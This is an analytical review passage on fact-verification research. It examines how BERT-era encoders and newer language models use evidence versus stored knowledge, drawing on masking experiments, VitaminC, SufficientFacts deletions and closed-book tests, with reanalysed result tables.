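Pratapa and colleagues designed a more direct test of what BERT and similar models had stored from Wikipedia during pre-training. In both the claim and the evidence, they replaced the titles of the Wikipedia pages retrieved for that claim with arbitrary markers. "David Carradine was not in Kung Fu" became "ent0 was not in ent1", and the evidence described ent0's role as a Shaolin monk in the 1970s television series ent1. As with Suntwal and colleagues' numbered tags, a model could still match the markers in the claim to those in the evidence.

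Accuracy fell for all three models that Pratapa and colleagues had trained on ordinary text. Transformer-XH, like KGAT, combines information from several evidence sentences.

| Model | Names visible | Names masked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.3 | 73.2 | 4.1 |
| Transformer-XH | 76.7 | 70.4 | 6.3 |
| KGAT | 77.5 | 74.3 | 3.2 |

Pratapa and colleagues attribute the fall to the models' reliance on factual knowledge. But these models had never encountered such markers in training, and unfamiliar input can itself lower accuracy. When Pratapa and colleagues trained BERT on masked claims and evidence, it scored 75.7 per cent on the masked development set, regaining 2.5 of the 4.1 points without seeing the names. Most of the original fall therefore probably came from unfamiliar input. Lost knowledge might explain the remaining 1.6 points, or about 320 of the 19,998 development claims.

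This estimate is rough and may be too high, because a name conveys more than facts about its bearer. A reader can infer that "David Carradine" is a man and that "Kung Fu" could be a title, which helps with interpreting the sentences. Replacing names with markers removes these clues too.

The estimate may also be too low. Training on masked text could have taught BERT to rely more on claim-only patterns such as "was not" to make up for missing knowledge. The evidence about Carradine still contains the name of his character, Kwai Chang Caine, so a model with enough stored knowledge could identify the actor and the series. Pratapa and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only names in page titles and may mishandle ambiguous ones.

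A more serious limitation is that the models rarely needed stored facts to find the right verdict, because the retrieval system had a recall of 94 per cent. When retrieval failed, FEVER's scoring still counted "supported" as correct for a true claim, even though a model with no relevant evidence should have answered NEI. A model that filled these gaps from memory would have gained accuracy, but only on a small share of the claims. Masking could therefore have had a small effect even if the models relied heavily on stored facts whenever evidence was missing.

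Masking avoids two problems that can affect tests with invented people and events. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that some studies compare a fictional dataset with an unrelated factual one, so a difference in scores may only reflect how hard the questions are. Others rewrite whole passages, which can move the evidence or change the steps needed to reach an answer. Pratapa and colleagues avoided both problems by using the same claims and evidence in both conditions, but their masking introduced another problem, unfamiliar markers.

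### VitaminC and the revision of facts

The symmetric test set is small, and its fictional evidence can sound odd. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) uses a larger and more natural source of contrasting evidence, Wikipedia's revision history. When an editor updates a fact, the old and new sentences are often almost identical but support different claims.

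They collected about 200 million revisions and used a BERT classifier to select about 305,000 edited sentences that might contain a factual change. Human annotators confirmed such a change in 107,056 of them. For each of these, an annotator wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another that the new sentence supports and the old one refutes. If no direct contradiction was possible, one of the verdicts could be "not enough information" (NEI). For example, one revision raised the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444, so the old sentence refutes the claim that there had been more than 400 cases and the new one supports it.

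To reduce word matching, the annotators avoided copying exact figures from the evidence where possible. In the example, a model has to compare 400 with 444 instead of looking for the same number twice. The final dataset, VitaminC, contains 325,724 pairs from real revisions and 163,180 from synthetic ones, which annotators created from FEVER in the same way as the symmetric test set.

A claim-only classifier scored 50 per cent on the real revisions, no better than always answering "supported". In the synthetic part, each claim appears with one supporting and one refuting text, so a classifier that ignores the evidence cannot score above 50 per cent.

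Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay mainly tested ALBERT, a successor to BERT that shares parameters between its layers. The next table gives results in per cent for two sizes of the model. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims whose verdict changed when the evidence did.

| Model and training data | Accuracy on real revisions | Accuracy on synthetic revisions | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
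| ALBERT-base, FEVER | 54.8 | 79.2 | 55.5 |
| ALBERT-base, VitaminC and FEVER | 86.3 | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, FEVER | 58.6 | 84.2 | 64.6 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, VitaminC and FEVER | 88.9 | 94.0 | 90.9 |

The smaller model trained on FEVER kept its verdict for 44 per cent of the claims when the evidence changed, yet it classified 79 per cent of the synthetic pairs correctly. Both figures can be true because a model that gives the same supported or refuted verdict to both versions is still right about one of them. The error rate on single pairs therefore understates how often a model fails to respond to a change in the evidence.

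The low scores on real revisions may reflect difficulty with numbers rather than a failure to use the evidence. In a sample of these claims, 48 per cent were about quantities, compared with 9 per cent in a synthetic sample. A model can use the evidence and still fail if it cannot correctly compare 444 with 400. Numerical changes are so common in VitaminC that *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) extracted 5,227 test cases in which changing only a number reverses the verdict.

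Like the symmetric test set, VitaminC can show that a verdict did not change, but not why. For some of its claims, though, stored facts can hardly be the reason, because about 15 per cent of the claims from real revisions are about COVID-19 and ALBERT came out in 2019, before the pandemic. If FEVER-trained ALBERT ignored the evidence for these claims as often as for comparable older ones, stored facts about the events could not be the cause, and wording, difficulty with numbers or a default verdict would be better explanations.

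ALBERT also did much better than BERT on the symmetric test set. Trained on FEVER alone, the smaller version of ALBERT scored 81.2 per cent and the larger one 87.1 per cent. Including the original pairs could have raised BERT's score from 58.3 per cent to at most 68.7, so a difference between versions of the test set cannot explain the whole gap. Training on FEVER therefore does not inevitably cause the severe neglect of evidence found in 2019.

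Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay also gave a handful of examples to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. It correctly accepted the claim that Turner Broadcasting System owned Cartoon Network when the evidence agreed. When they replaced the evidence with a sentence naming The Walt Disney Company as the only owner, GPT-3 answered "neither" instead of "false". A model that followed its stored facts would still have answered "true". With so few examples, this is only an illustration, but it shows that a model can fail to follow contrary evidence without repeating its stored answer.

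### Altered numbers in claims about the world

More recent studies test language models through prompts, without training them on FEVER. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) changed numbers in true claims from QuanTemp, a dataset of numerical claims from fact-checking sites, but left the evidence unchanged, so the correct verdict became "false". The models could answer only true or false, not NEI.

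Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5 accepted 76 per cent of the original true claims and rejected 89 per cent of the versions with a random replacement number. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, without its extended reasoning mode, accepted 83 per cent and rejected 97 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, accepted 85 per cent and rejected 79 per cent.

Claim-only patterns do not easily explain these results. A model that relied on wording would rarely react to a changed number, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100 per cent. For all three models, the sum is more than 160 per cent. Stored facts could still explain the results, because a model that remembered a company's revenue could accept the true figure and reject the false one without using the evidence. Changing the claim while leaving the evidence true therefore helps to rule out wording, but only fictional or outdated evidence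 also makes the correct verdict conflict with stored facts.

Some of the lowest scores are a poor measure of whether models neglect evidence. When Aarnes and Setty replaced the digits in claims with "#" signs, GPT-5 rejected only 20 per cent of the claims. The expected verdict was "false", but a claim with a hidden number has no definite truth value. The models often treated the signs as placeholders and accepted the claim, which is reasonable if the evidence contains a number that fits.

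### Evidence against the model's own verdict

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when evidence contradicts a model's earlier verdict. They asked seven language models to judge each claim several times without evidence, and treated a model as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. They then supplied evidence that contradicted this verdict and asked again.

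For claims that a model had judged correctly, the contradicting evidence was false. GPT-4o had made it from accurate evidence by replacing key names or rewriting the content to change its meaning. For claims that a model had judged incorrectly, the evidence was accurate. Both kinds of claim came from QuanTemp, PolitiFact and Snopes. A further test used 3,995 true claims that the models had judged false without evidence. These claims were about events in 2024 and 2025, too recent to be in the models' training data.

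The table shows the percentage of confident verdicts that changed to match the evidence. For the first column, Sun and colleagues report the opposite figure, the percentage of correct verdicts that a model kept.

| Model | Correct verdict, false evidence | Wrong verdict, accurate evidence | Wrong verdict on a recent event, accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 | 41 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44 | 44 | 29 |
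| Phi-4 | 51 | 43 | 24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49 | 30 | 91 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 25 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70 | 31 | 95 |

A model that always followed the evidence would score 100 in every column. Most of the models scored far below that, but they were prompted to consider their own knowledge as well as the evidence. Sun and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched the claim's actual truth, so DeepSeek-V3 did well by rejecting false evidence in 72 per cent of cases. Under FEVER's definition of the task, each of those verdicts would be an error if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

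It is also unclear how often the false evidence contradicted the verdict. Replacing a key name can turn a text that refutes a claim into one about somebody else, which no longer settles the claim. The right answer would then be NEI, but the main test offered only support and refute, and Sun and colleagues excluded claims on which a model declined to answer. Such cases may partly explain why most models kept their verdicts more often after a change of names than after a full rewrite.

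Differences in the clarity of the evidence may also explain Llama's results. It followed false evidence in 70 per cent of cases but accurate evidence in only 31 per cent. Reliance on stored facts does not predict this gap. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to contradict the original text, whereas accurate evidence from fact-checking sites can be indirect or incomplete. In a supplementary test on health claims, which also allowed the verdict "unproven", Llama followed false evidence in 69 per cent of confident cases and accurate evidence in 74 per cent. The gap in the main test therefore seems to depend on the dataset and the available labels.

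A consistent verdict without evidence is not necessarily based on stored knowledge either. Before it saw any evidence, Mistral-7B was right on only 15 per cent of the claims from QuanTemp, PolitiFact and Snopes. Guessing between two labels would give about 50 per cent, so some systematic preference must have affected its answers. Refutations made up 86 per cent of Mistral's confident, correct verdicts and more than 59 per cent of the other models'. False claims are common on fact-checking sites, so a model that defaulted to "refute" would often give the correct verdict and keep to it, as if it were using stored knowledge.

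The recent events provide better evidence on this point, because Gemini 2.5 Flash could not have stored reports of events that happened after its training data ended. When the claims on which it had wavered are included, it still rejected 74 per cent of the true claims after receiving accurate evidence. Outdated facts may have contradicted some claims, but the model may also have treated unfamiliar events as false. Llama accepted 97 per cent of these claims once it had evidence. Since every claim in this test was true, that score could reflect careful reading or a tendency to accept any claim accompanied by text. Testing false claims about equally recent events would distinguish the two.

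### Results from other tasks and from natural evidence

Studies of other tasks suggest that how much models rely on stored facts depends on what they have to do with the text. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models often relied entirely on parametric knowledge when they had to combine it with a new, contrary premise over several steps. Reporting contrary information seems to be easier. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes an experiment in which models turned factual and counterfactual data into prose. The judge that agreed best with human ratings, Kimi K3, scored the counterfactual texts only 0.05 points lower than the factual ones on a five-point scale. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the difference was three to four times as large.

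Claim verification lies between these two tasks. A model that sees "American actor" in both the claim and the evidence needs to do little more than match them, while a claim about a revised statistic may require a calculation. Walters and colleagues' test on athletes is a fairly simple case with genuine evidence, and gemma-4-31b followed the current Wikipedia page every time the prompt included it. Sun and colleagues may therefore have found lower rates because their claims were harder, because they invited models to use outside knowledge, or because their models were older, all dating from 2025 or earlier.

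*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) argues that artificial conflicts do not represent what a search engine returns, and introduces DRUID, a dataset of real claims with evidence retrieved from the web, some of it insufficient. *CUB* (2025) uses DRUID with prompts that include or omit the evidence, and labels some of the texts as conflicting or irrelevant. Such evidence is closer to practical fact-checking, but it lacks matched versions that differ by a single fact. If a model keeps its verdict, the experimenter must check whether the text was clear enough to change it before attributing the result to stored facts or the wording of the claim.

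## Removing evidence from fine-tuned encoders

Experimenters can delete part of the evidence without inventing facts or finding contradicting text, but they must make sure that the remaining text no longer settles the claim. In 2022, Atanasova and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on each of three datasets (FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer), deleted parts of the gold evidence, and asked people whether the remaining text still settled the claim. They compared the models' verdicts with these human judgements and published the shortened evidence as a test set called SufficientFacts.

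### Deletions that leave fluent text

Atanasova and colleagues deleted either a whole sentence of evidence or a phrase that could be removed without making the sentence ungrammatical. They used parsing software and date templates to find seven kinds of phrase: prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, and modifiers consisting of nouns, adjectives, adverbs, numbers or parts of dates. They deleted only phrases from VitaminC, because its evidence consists of single sentences. They decided against replacing names with pronouns, because a new word could itself change the verdict. They also kept the title of the Wikipedia page in front of each sentence so that a reader could tell who "he" or "she" was.

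Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for sufficient_facts*, which describes the test set, includes an example of a deletion. The claim is "Unison (Celine Dion album) was originally released by Atlantic Records." According to the evidence, the album was released by Columbia Records on 2 April 1990, and all three models correctly answered refuted. The software then deleted "by Columbia Records". The remaining sentence gives the date but no record company, so the correct verdict is NEI, but none of the three models switched to it.

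Three crowd workers judged each shortened text. They could answer that it was still enough because the deleted words were irrelevant, that it was still enough because the rest repeated the same information, or that it was not enough. The majority decided. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so the workers' agreement was 81 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The original labels of FEVER and HoVer had lower agreement, at 0.68 and 0.63. The workers first had to pass a qualification test, where one of their main difficulties was keeping common knowledge out of their judgements.

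The workers were told to answer "not enough" if the deleted words were relevant and the remaining text did not repeat them. This instruction was slightly flawed, because a text that contains two independent reasons to refute a claim still refutes it after losing one. Some of the evidence that the workers judged insufficient may therefore have been sufficient.

### HoVer and its two labels

Claims in HoVer, unlike those in FEVER and VitaminC, depend on two to four Wikipedia articles. For *HoVer*, Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers turn question-and-answer pairs into claims based on two articles, then lengthen some of them by replacing a name with a description from another article. In a claim about the car that Patrick Carpentier drives, "Patrick Carpentier" became "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". To verify the longer claim, a model must first find out who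 that was.

Jiang and colleagues planned to use the same three verdicts as FEVER, but annotators could not reliably separate refuted from NEI. For example, one claim was that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence described a 2010 film he made with an English director. This seems to refute the claim, but Bale could have made another film that year. In a check of 100 claims, another annotator agreed with the majority label only 63 per cent of the time. When Jiang and colleagues merged refuted and NEI into "not supported", agreement rose to 90 per cent.

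A model trained on HoVer therefore has no separate label for abstaining. If the evidence refutes a claim, the correct label is "not supported" both before and after the deletion, so Atanasova and colleagues could use only supported claims. A model fails on these claims if it still answers "supported" after the deletion. If it answers "not supported" because it wrongly classifies the claim as false, the answer is still counted as detecting the missing evidence.

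HoVer's claims also contain some clues to their labels. Jiang and colleagues knew of the negations in FEVER and limited them in HoVer. Even so, BERT scored 63.7 per cent without any evidence, compared with 81.2 per cent with gold evidence and 50 per cent for always giving the same answer. Length may be one of the clues. In the training data, 72 per cent of the two-article claims are supported but only 41 per cent of the four-article claims, which are much longer on average. In the development set, which Atanasova and colleagues used for testing, 46 per cent of the two-article claims are supported, so accepting short claims would not help there. BERT's accuracy without evidence was indeed lowest on these claims, at 57.5 per cent.

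### The 430 failures

Atanasova and colleagues started from claims that all three models had classified correctly with full evidence. After the deletions, they sorted the cases into three groups by whether all three models still gave a verdict other than NEI, all three switched to NEI ("not supported" for HoVer), or the models disagreed. They took 200 cases from each group for each combination of dataset and deletion type, 3,000 in total. The released version has 2,600, with fewer sentence deletions.

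The next table covers the 1,000 cases in which all three models treated the remaining evidence as sufficient, and shows what the annotators decided.

| Dataset and deletion | Enough: deleted words irrelevant | Enough: information repeated | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, sentences | 61 | 20 | 119 |
| HoVer, sentences | 32 | 12 | 156 |
| FEVER, phrases | 146 | 3 | 51 |
| HoVer, phrases | 139 | 6 | 55 |
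| VitaminC, phrases | 146 | 5 | 49 |
| Total | 524 | 46 | 430 |

In 430 of the 1,000 cases, all three models were wrong not to abstain. These were 275 of the 400 sentence deletions (69 per cent) and 155 of the 600 phrase deletions (26 per cent). When all three models switched to "not enough information" (NEI), the annotators agreed with them in 972 of 1,000 cases.

The gap between sentences and phrases does not directly measure how well the models coped with each, because gold sentences are supposed to be necessary, while the software picked phrases by their grammar and most were irrelevant to the claim. A fairer comparison uses only the cases that the annotators judged insufficient, across all three groups. All three models failed in 275 of 977 such cases for sentences (28 per cent) and in 155 of 1,248 for phrases (12 per cent). Missing sentences were still harder to detect, but the difference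 between HoVer and FEVER almost disappears, with 29 and 27 per cent for sentences. HoVer's 156 failures thus seem largely due to its sentences being necessary more often.

### Why 430 in 1,000 is not a failure rate

Even these percentages depend on the decision to sample the three groups equally. Suppose that, among all possible deletions, a share s leaves the three models agreed that the evidence is sufficient, a share n leaves them agreed that it is insufficient, and a share d leaves them divided. The annotators found insufficient evidence in 43.0, 97.2 and 82.3 per cent of these groups. If those proportions hold generally, the share of insufficient cases in which all three models fail is:

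0.430s / (0.430s + 0.972n + 0.823d)

The rate is 19 per cent if the three groups are equal in size, as they are in the sample. It would be 66 per cent if the first group made up 80 per cent of all deletions and the others 10 per cent each, and 5 per cent if the second group made up 80 per cent instead. Atanasova and colleagues do not report the natural sizes of the groups, so the true rate could be inside or outside this range.

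The rate also depends on the choice of claims. Atanasova and colleagues kept only claims that all three models had got right. A model that ignores the evidence can classify a claim correctly only if the wording or a stored fact happens to suggest the right verdict, so the sample is missing claims for which these suggest the wrong one. This probably makes reliance on wording or memory look more common than it is.

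### Results by phrase and by model

The models were worst at noticing missing adverbs (21 per cent accuracy) and best at noticing missing parts of dates (63 per cent). A FEVER claim that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers* suggests why adverbs are hard. Removing the word "heavily" from the evidence leaves only the extent of the revision in doubt, so a model can accept the claim by reading the text a little too loosely, without relying on memory. A missing date is easier to notice if the claim is about a date, because the evidence then contains nothing to compare it with.

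Of the three models, BERT detected insufficient evidence least often and ALBERT most often. ALBERT was also the most likely to reject evidence that was still sufficient, and BERT the least likely. ALBERT may therefore have tended to abstain more in general, rather than being better at detecting missing evidence. The table shows macro F1, which accounts for both kinds of error, in per cent.

| Dataset | Test | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
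|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Ordinary test set | 87.2 | 88.7 | 86.7 |
| FEVER | SufficientFacts | 59.5 | 59.1 | 63.0 |
| HoVer | Ordinary test set | 80.8 | 83.4 | 76.9 |
| HoVer | SufficientFacts | 58.2 | 64.8 | 66.3 |
| VitaminC | Ordinary test set | 82.3 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| VitaminC | SufficientFacts | 58.5 | 69.1 | 66.6 |

Of the three models, ALBERT scores highest on SufficientFacts for FEVER and HoVer but lowest on their ordinary test sets. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model abstains when it should.

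Later encoders trained for this purpose have scored higher on SufficientFacts. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored an F1 of 0.908 on the NEI verdict. But about 74 per cent of the cases in the original sample are NEI, so a model that always answered NEI would score an F1 of 0.85 on a test set with the same mix.

### Claim patterns or world knowledge

Atanasova and colleagues assume that in the 430 failures, the models either based their verdicts "only on patterns observed in claims" or defaulted to world knowledge from pre-training. They did not test either explanation on these cases.

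A separate error analysis in "Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence" comes closer to testing what the models rely on, because it gave them the claims from SufficientFacts without any evidence. On HoVer, BERT still answered "supported" for 36 per cent of the claims, RoBERTa for 23 per cent and ALBERT for 14 per cent. On FEVER and VitaminC, the models gave a verdict other than "not enough information" for fewer than 4 per cent.

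These low figures are hard to reconcile with either cause acting alone. A model that relies only on the claim's wording, or only on stored knowledge, should give the same verdict whether it is given part of the evidence or none. All three models failed on 170 of the 1,200 FEVER cases. Without evidence, each model gave a verdict on fewer than 4 per cent of the 1,200, or at most 47, so it must have abstained on at least 123 of those 170 claims (72 per cent). For VitaminC, the same calculation gives at least 26 of 49. It is much less informative for HoVer, where BERT's 36 per cent could include all 211 failures and even ALBERT's 14 per cent could include about four fifths of them.

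In some of the failures, the model changed its verdict. Atanasova and colleagues report that BERT called the claim about *Unison* refuted when it saw the full evidence, but supported after "by Columbia Records" was deleted. If both verdicts come from the same training run, the claim and BERT's stored facts were the same each time, so the deleted phrase must have affected the first verdict. A stored fact about the record company would also have led BERT to answer refuted, not supported. Counting such reversals among the failures on FEVER and VitaminC would show how often claim-only patterns and stored knowledge cannot explain the verdicts on their own.

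Stored knowledge is a more plausible explanation for another of their examples. RoBERTa labelled the claim "The Times is a website" as refuted without any evidence, even after extra training in abstention. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that it relied on knowledge of common facts, presumably that *The Times* is a newspaper. But RoBERTa may instead have learned to reject claims that end in "is a website". Replacing *The Times* with the name of an actual website would help distinguish between these explanations, because a model that relies on stored facts should then label the claim as supported.

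### Word overlap and partial support

If the models mostly abstain without evidence but not with incomplete evidence, something in the remaining text must lead them to reach a verdict. Word overlap is an obvious candidate. Atanasova and colleagues found that FEVER's evidence shares 69 per cent of its words with the claim when the claim is supported, 59 per cent when it is refuted and 54 per cent when it is NEI. A model can learn that high overlap means support and low overlap means NEI. Deleting all the evidence reduces the overlap to zero, but deleting a short phrase hardly changes it. The shortened sentence about *Unison* still shares the album's title and "originally released" with the claim, but no longer mentions a different record company. A model that relies on overlap would therefore switch from refuted to supported, as BERT did.

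Atanasova and colleagues also tested the models on evidence from other claims, choosing the text that shared the most words with the claim. On FEVER, the models abstained in 82 to 85 per cent of cases, so overlapping words alone did not usually prompt a decision. They still made decisions far more often than for the SufficientFacts claims without evidence, though the comparison is rough because the two results come from different sets of claims. On VitaminC, the models abstained in only 70 to 81 per cent of cases, but there the closest text from another claim could be an earlier or later version of the same sentence. That text might settle the claim, making a decision correct.

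One claim in HoVer credits the Bragg–Gray cavity theory, a theory about measuring radiation, to Louis Harold Gray, William Lawrence Bragg and "a man knighted in the year 1920". After the deletion, the evidence stated only that William Henry Bragg was knighted in 1920, yet RoBERTa called the claim supported. Atanasova and colleagues list this as a possible spurious correlation, a misleading association learned in training, but do not say which one. RoBERTa may have checked only the part of the claim that the text confirms. That could result from weak reasoning across several sentences, which Atanasova and colleagues suggest is part of the reason models miss deleted sentences in general. The shared words "knighted" and "1920" could also have led to the verdict, as could a stored fact about who developed the theory.

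The NEI examples used in training can also contribute if they teach a model to recognise NEI only by a change of topic. When Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa with random passages as NEI examples, it labelled claims with relevant but insufficient text as supported in 57 per cent of cases and refuted in 21 per cent.

None of this rules out claim-only patterns or parametric knowledge. A model has to decide whether to abstain and, if it doesn't, whether to accept or reject the claim. Overlap between the claim and the evidence could determine whether it abstains, while the claim's wording or a stored fact determines whether it accepts or rejects. Such a model would abstain when given only the claim, but would still rely on the claim's wording or stored knowledge when given part of the evidence.

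### Controls for the same cases

To find the cause of the 430 failures, an experimenter would have to run several controls on those claims and compare the verdicts case by case. The first is a claim-only classifier without pre-training, which would show whether the claims' wording alone can predict the models' verdicts. The second is to give the original models an empty evidence field, as Atanasova and colleagues did, but to report the results for the 430 claims separately. The third is to replace the names in both the claim and the remaining evidence with numbered markers. The table shows the results each cause would produce if it acted alone.

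| Cause | Claim-only classifier without pre-training | Original model, empty evidence field | Original model, names masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-only pattern | Predicts the model's verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Parametric knowledge | Near chance | Same verdict | NEI or a guess |
| Word overlap | Near chance | NEI | Same verdict |
| Weak multi-sentence reasoning | Near chance | NEI | Same verdict |

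Nearly half of the failures (211 of 430) come from HoVer, and they are less useful for this purpose. All of them are true claims that the models called supported, and a stored fact, high overlap or a preference for the most common training label would each lead to that answer. On HoVer, a switch to "not supported" can also mean that the model either abstained or rejected the claim.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compares two language models' verdicts with and without evidence, claim by claim. For 300 claims, it replaces the evidence with material written for other claims. The smaller model still decided on 43 claims, and in 33 of these it repeated the verdict it had given with sufficient evidence. The larger model decided on 21 and repeated its verdict in 17. A repeated verdict shows that the model did not need the evidence, but the verdict could have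 come from either the claim's wording or the model's stored knowledge.

An empty field can also give a misleading result if a model has learned to answer NEI whenever it sees a placeholder, as Qiu and colleagues' DeBERTa did. Atanasova and colleagues' models had seen actual text beside FEVER's NEI claims, so they are less likely to have learned this shortcut. Deletion has a milder form of the same problem. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) warns that deletion shortens the evidence, and a model could take the shorter length as a sign of insufficiency without reading the text. Replacing the deleted passage with an irrelevant one of similar length avoids this.

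To account for the effect of unfamiliar markers, the experimenter could also train a second model on masked text, as Pratapa and colleagues did. Rephrasing the remaining evidence so that it shares fewer words with the claim could help separate reliance on word overlap from weak multi-sentence reasoning. A model that relies on overlap should then abstain more often, while one that checks only part of the claim should still accept it.

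## Language models asked for a verdict without evidence

In closed-book verification, an experimenter asks a general-purpose language model whether a claim is true and supplies no evidence. The model can answer without any training on labelled claims, so if it does better than chance, it must have learned something useful in pre-training. This makes closed-book tests the most direct way to look for parametric knowledge, but pre-training also gives a model other ways to tell true claims from false ones.

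### BERT as a fact checker

In *Language Models as Fact Checkers?*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2020) tested BERT as a fact checker without giving it evidence. BERT cannot answer questions, but it can fill in a missing word, so two people checked 50 FEVER claims by hiding a word in each. They counted a claim as supported if BERT suggested the hidden word and as refuted if it suggested a different one. For example, they hid "Virginia" in the claim that Thomas Jefferson founded the University of Virginia after retiring, and BERT suggested the same word, so they counted the claim as supported. The two people's average accuracy was 55 per cent.

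Lee and colleagues then automatically hid the last word of every FEVER claim. Of the claims where BERT's suggestion matched the hidden word, 56 per cent were supported. About half of all FEVER claims are supported, so a match was only a weak sign that a claim was true.

Their full system hid the last name in the claim and let BERT complete the sentence. An inference model compared the completed sentence with the original claim, and a small classifier trained on FEVER turned the comparison into one of three verdicts. The system scored 49 per cent, compared with 33 for guessing and 57 for a BERT model fine-tuned on the claims alone. Some of that 49 per cent may come from claim-only patterns rather than stored facts, because the classifier could have learned such patterns from FEVER's labels. The published precision and recall imply that the system labelled about three quarters of all claims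 as supported. It recognised only 15 per cent of the NEI claims.

Some errors came from the form of the question. BERT filled the gap in "Tim Roth was born in ___" with "London" instead of "1961". Lee and colleagues explain that Wikipedia puts birth years in brackets after the name and uses "was born in" for places. BERT may have stored the year but been unable to produce it in that position, so a closed-book test can also underestimate a model's stored knowledge.

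### Five open models on three datasets

Newer models can be asked for a verdict directly. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models only the claim and asked whether it was supported or refuted, with no option to abstain. The claims came from HoVer, ClimateFEVER and FEVEROUS, another dataset based on Wikipedia. All the models scored above 50 per cent, and Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that parametric knowledge is enough to settle a substantial share of the claims.

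How large a portion is hard to see from accuracy, which also depends on the mix of labels and on the model's default answer. A standard correction for guessing removes both effects. Suppose that a model knows the answer for a share k of the supported claims and the same share of the refuted ones. For all other claims it guesses, answering "supported" with probability g. The share of supported claims that it accepts (Rₛ) and the share of refuted claims that it rejects (Rᵣ) are then:

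Rₛ = k + (1 − k)g

Rᵣ = k + (1 − k)(1 − g)

Adding the two equations eliminates g and gives k = Rₛ + Rᵣ − 1. On FEVEROUS, for example, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 34 per cent of the supported claims and rejected 91 per cent of the refuted ones, so k is 25 per cent. The table applies this correction to the published results, with all figures in percentages.

| Model | HoVer, accuracy | HoVer, k | FEVEROUS, accuracy | FEVEROUS, k | ClimateFEVER, accuracy | ClimateFEVER, k |
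|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 11 | 62 | 22 | 72 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | 13 | 62 | 23 | 75 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61 | 16 | 61 | 21 | 79 | 47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 18 | 64 | 25 | 82 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 83 | 54 |

An accuracy of 62 per cent on FEVEROUS thus corresponds to real information about roughly a quarter of the claims. On ClimateFEVER, the published figures imply that about 72 per cent of the claims have the same label. Llama 3.1 8B only equalled the score of a model that always gives that label, but its k of 53 per cent shows that its verdicts carried considerable information. Llama 3.1 70B has almost the same k, and it scored 11 points higher mostly because it chose the more common label more often.

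In the HoVer results, the figures for four of the models imply that about 59 per cent of the claims were refuted, while those for Llama 3.1 70B imply an even split. Bernardelle and colleagues may not have scored every model on the same claims, which would make the accuracies hard to compare. The correction helps here too, because k does not depend on the mix of labels.

The differences in k between the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters are surprisingly small. The missing option to abstain may partly explain this. By the same equations, Llama 3.1 70B answered "refuted" for 88 per cent of the FEVEROUS claims it did not know, compared with 58 per cent for the 8B version. The larger model may have answered "refuted" when it could not confirm a claim. If it also rejected true claims that it partly knew, k understates its stored knowledge.

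HoVer's "not supported" label includes claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, so a model may correctly remember that such a claim is true and still be marked wrong. Gold evidence raised accuracy on HoVer by only 1 to 10 points, compared with 14 to 20 points on FEVEROUS.

### When the model may abstain

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, let the model abstain. They studied HerO, a fact-checking system that is built from open models and came second in a 2024 competition on AVeriTeC. HerO normally searches for evidence, but they bypassed the search and asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge the 500 development claims from its own knowledge. They prompted the model to write three questions about the claim, answer them, and then choose one of AVeriTeC's four labels.

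Llama answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 235 claims (47 per cent), refuted for 133, supported for 99, and conflicting evidence for 33. Bakke and Heggelund conclude that the model had sufficient parametric knowledge to reach a verdict on about half of the claims. But a model can give a verdict without knowing the answer, and they do not report how many of these verdicts were correct. In the development set, 305 claims (about 61 per cent) are labelled refuted, so Llama failed to identify at least 172 of them.

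They do compare Llama's verdicts with those of a version of HerO that used evidence. The two models agreed on 108 of the 133 claims that Llama called refuted, and the published totals imply that they also agreed on 38 of the 99 it called supported. HerO called 67 per cent of all claims refuted and 28 per cent supported, so by chance they would have agreed on about 89 of the first group and 28 of the second. They agreed on about 29 more of the 232 claims than chance would predict. HerO also makes mistakes, so this doesn't measure Llama's accuracy, but it gives little reason to think that Llama knew the answer for half of the dataset.

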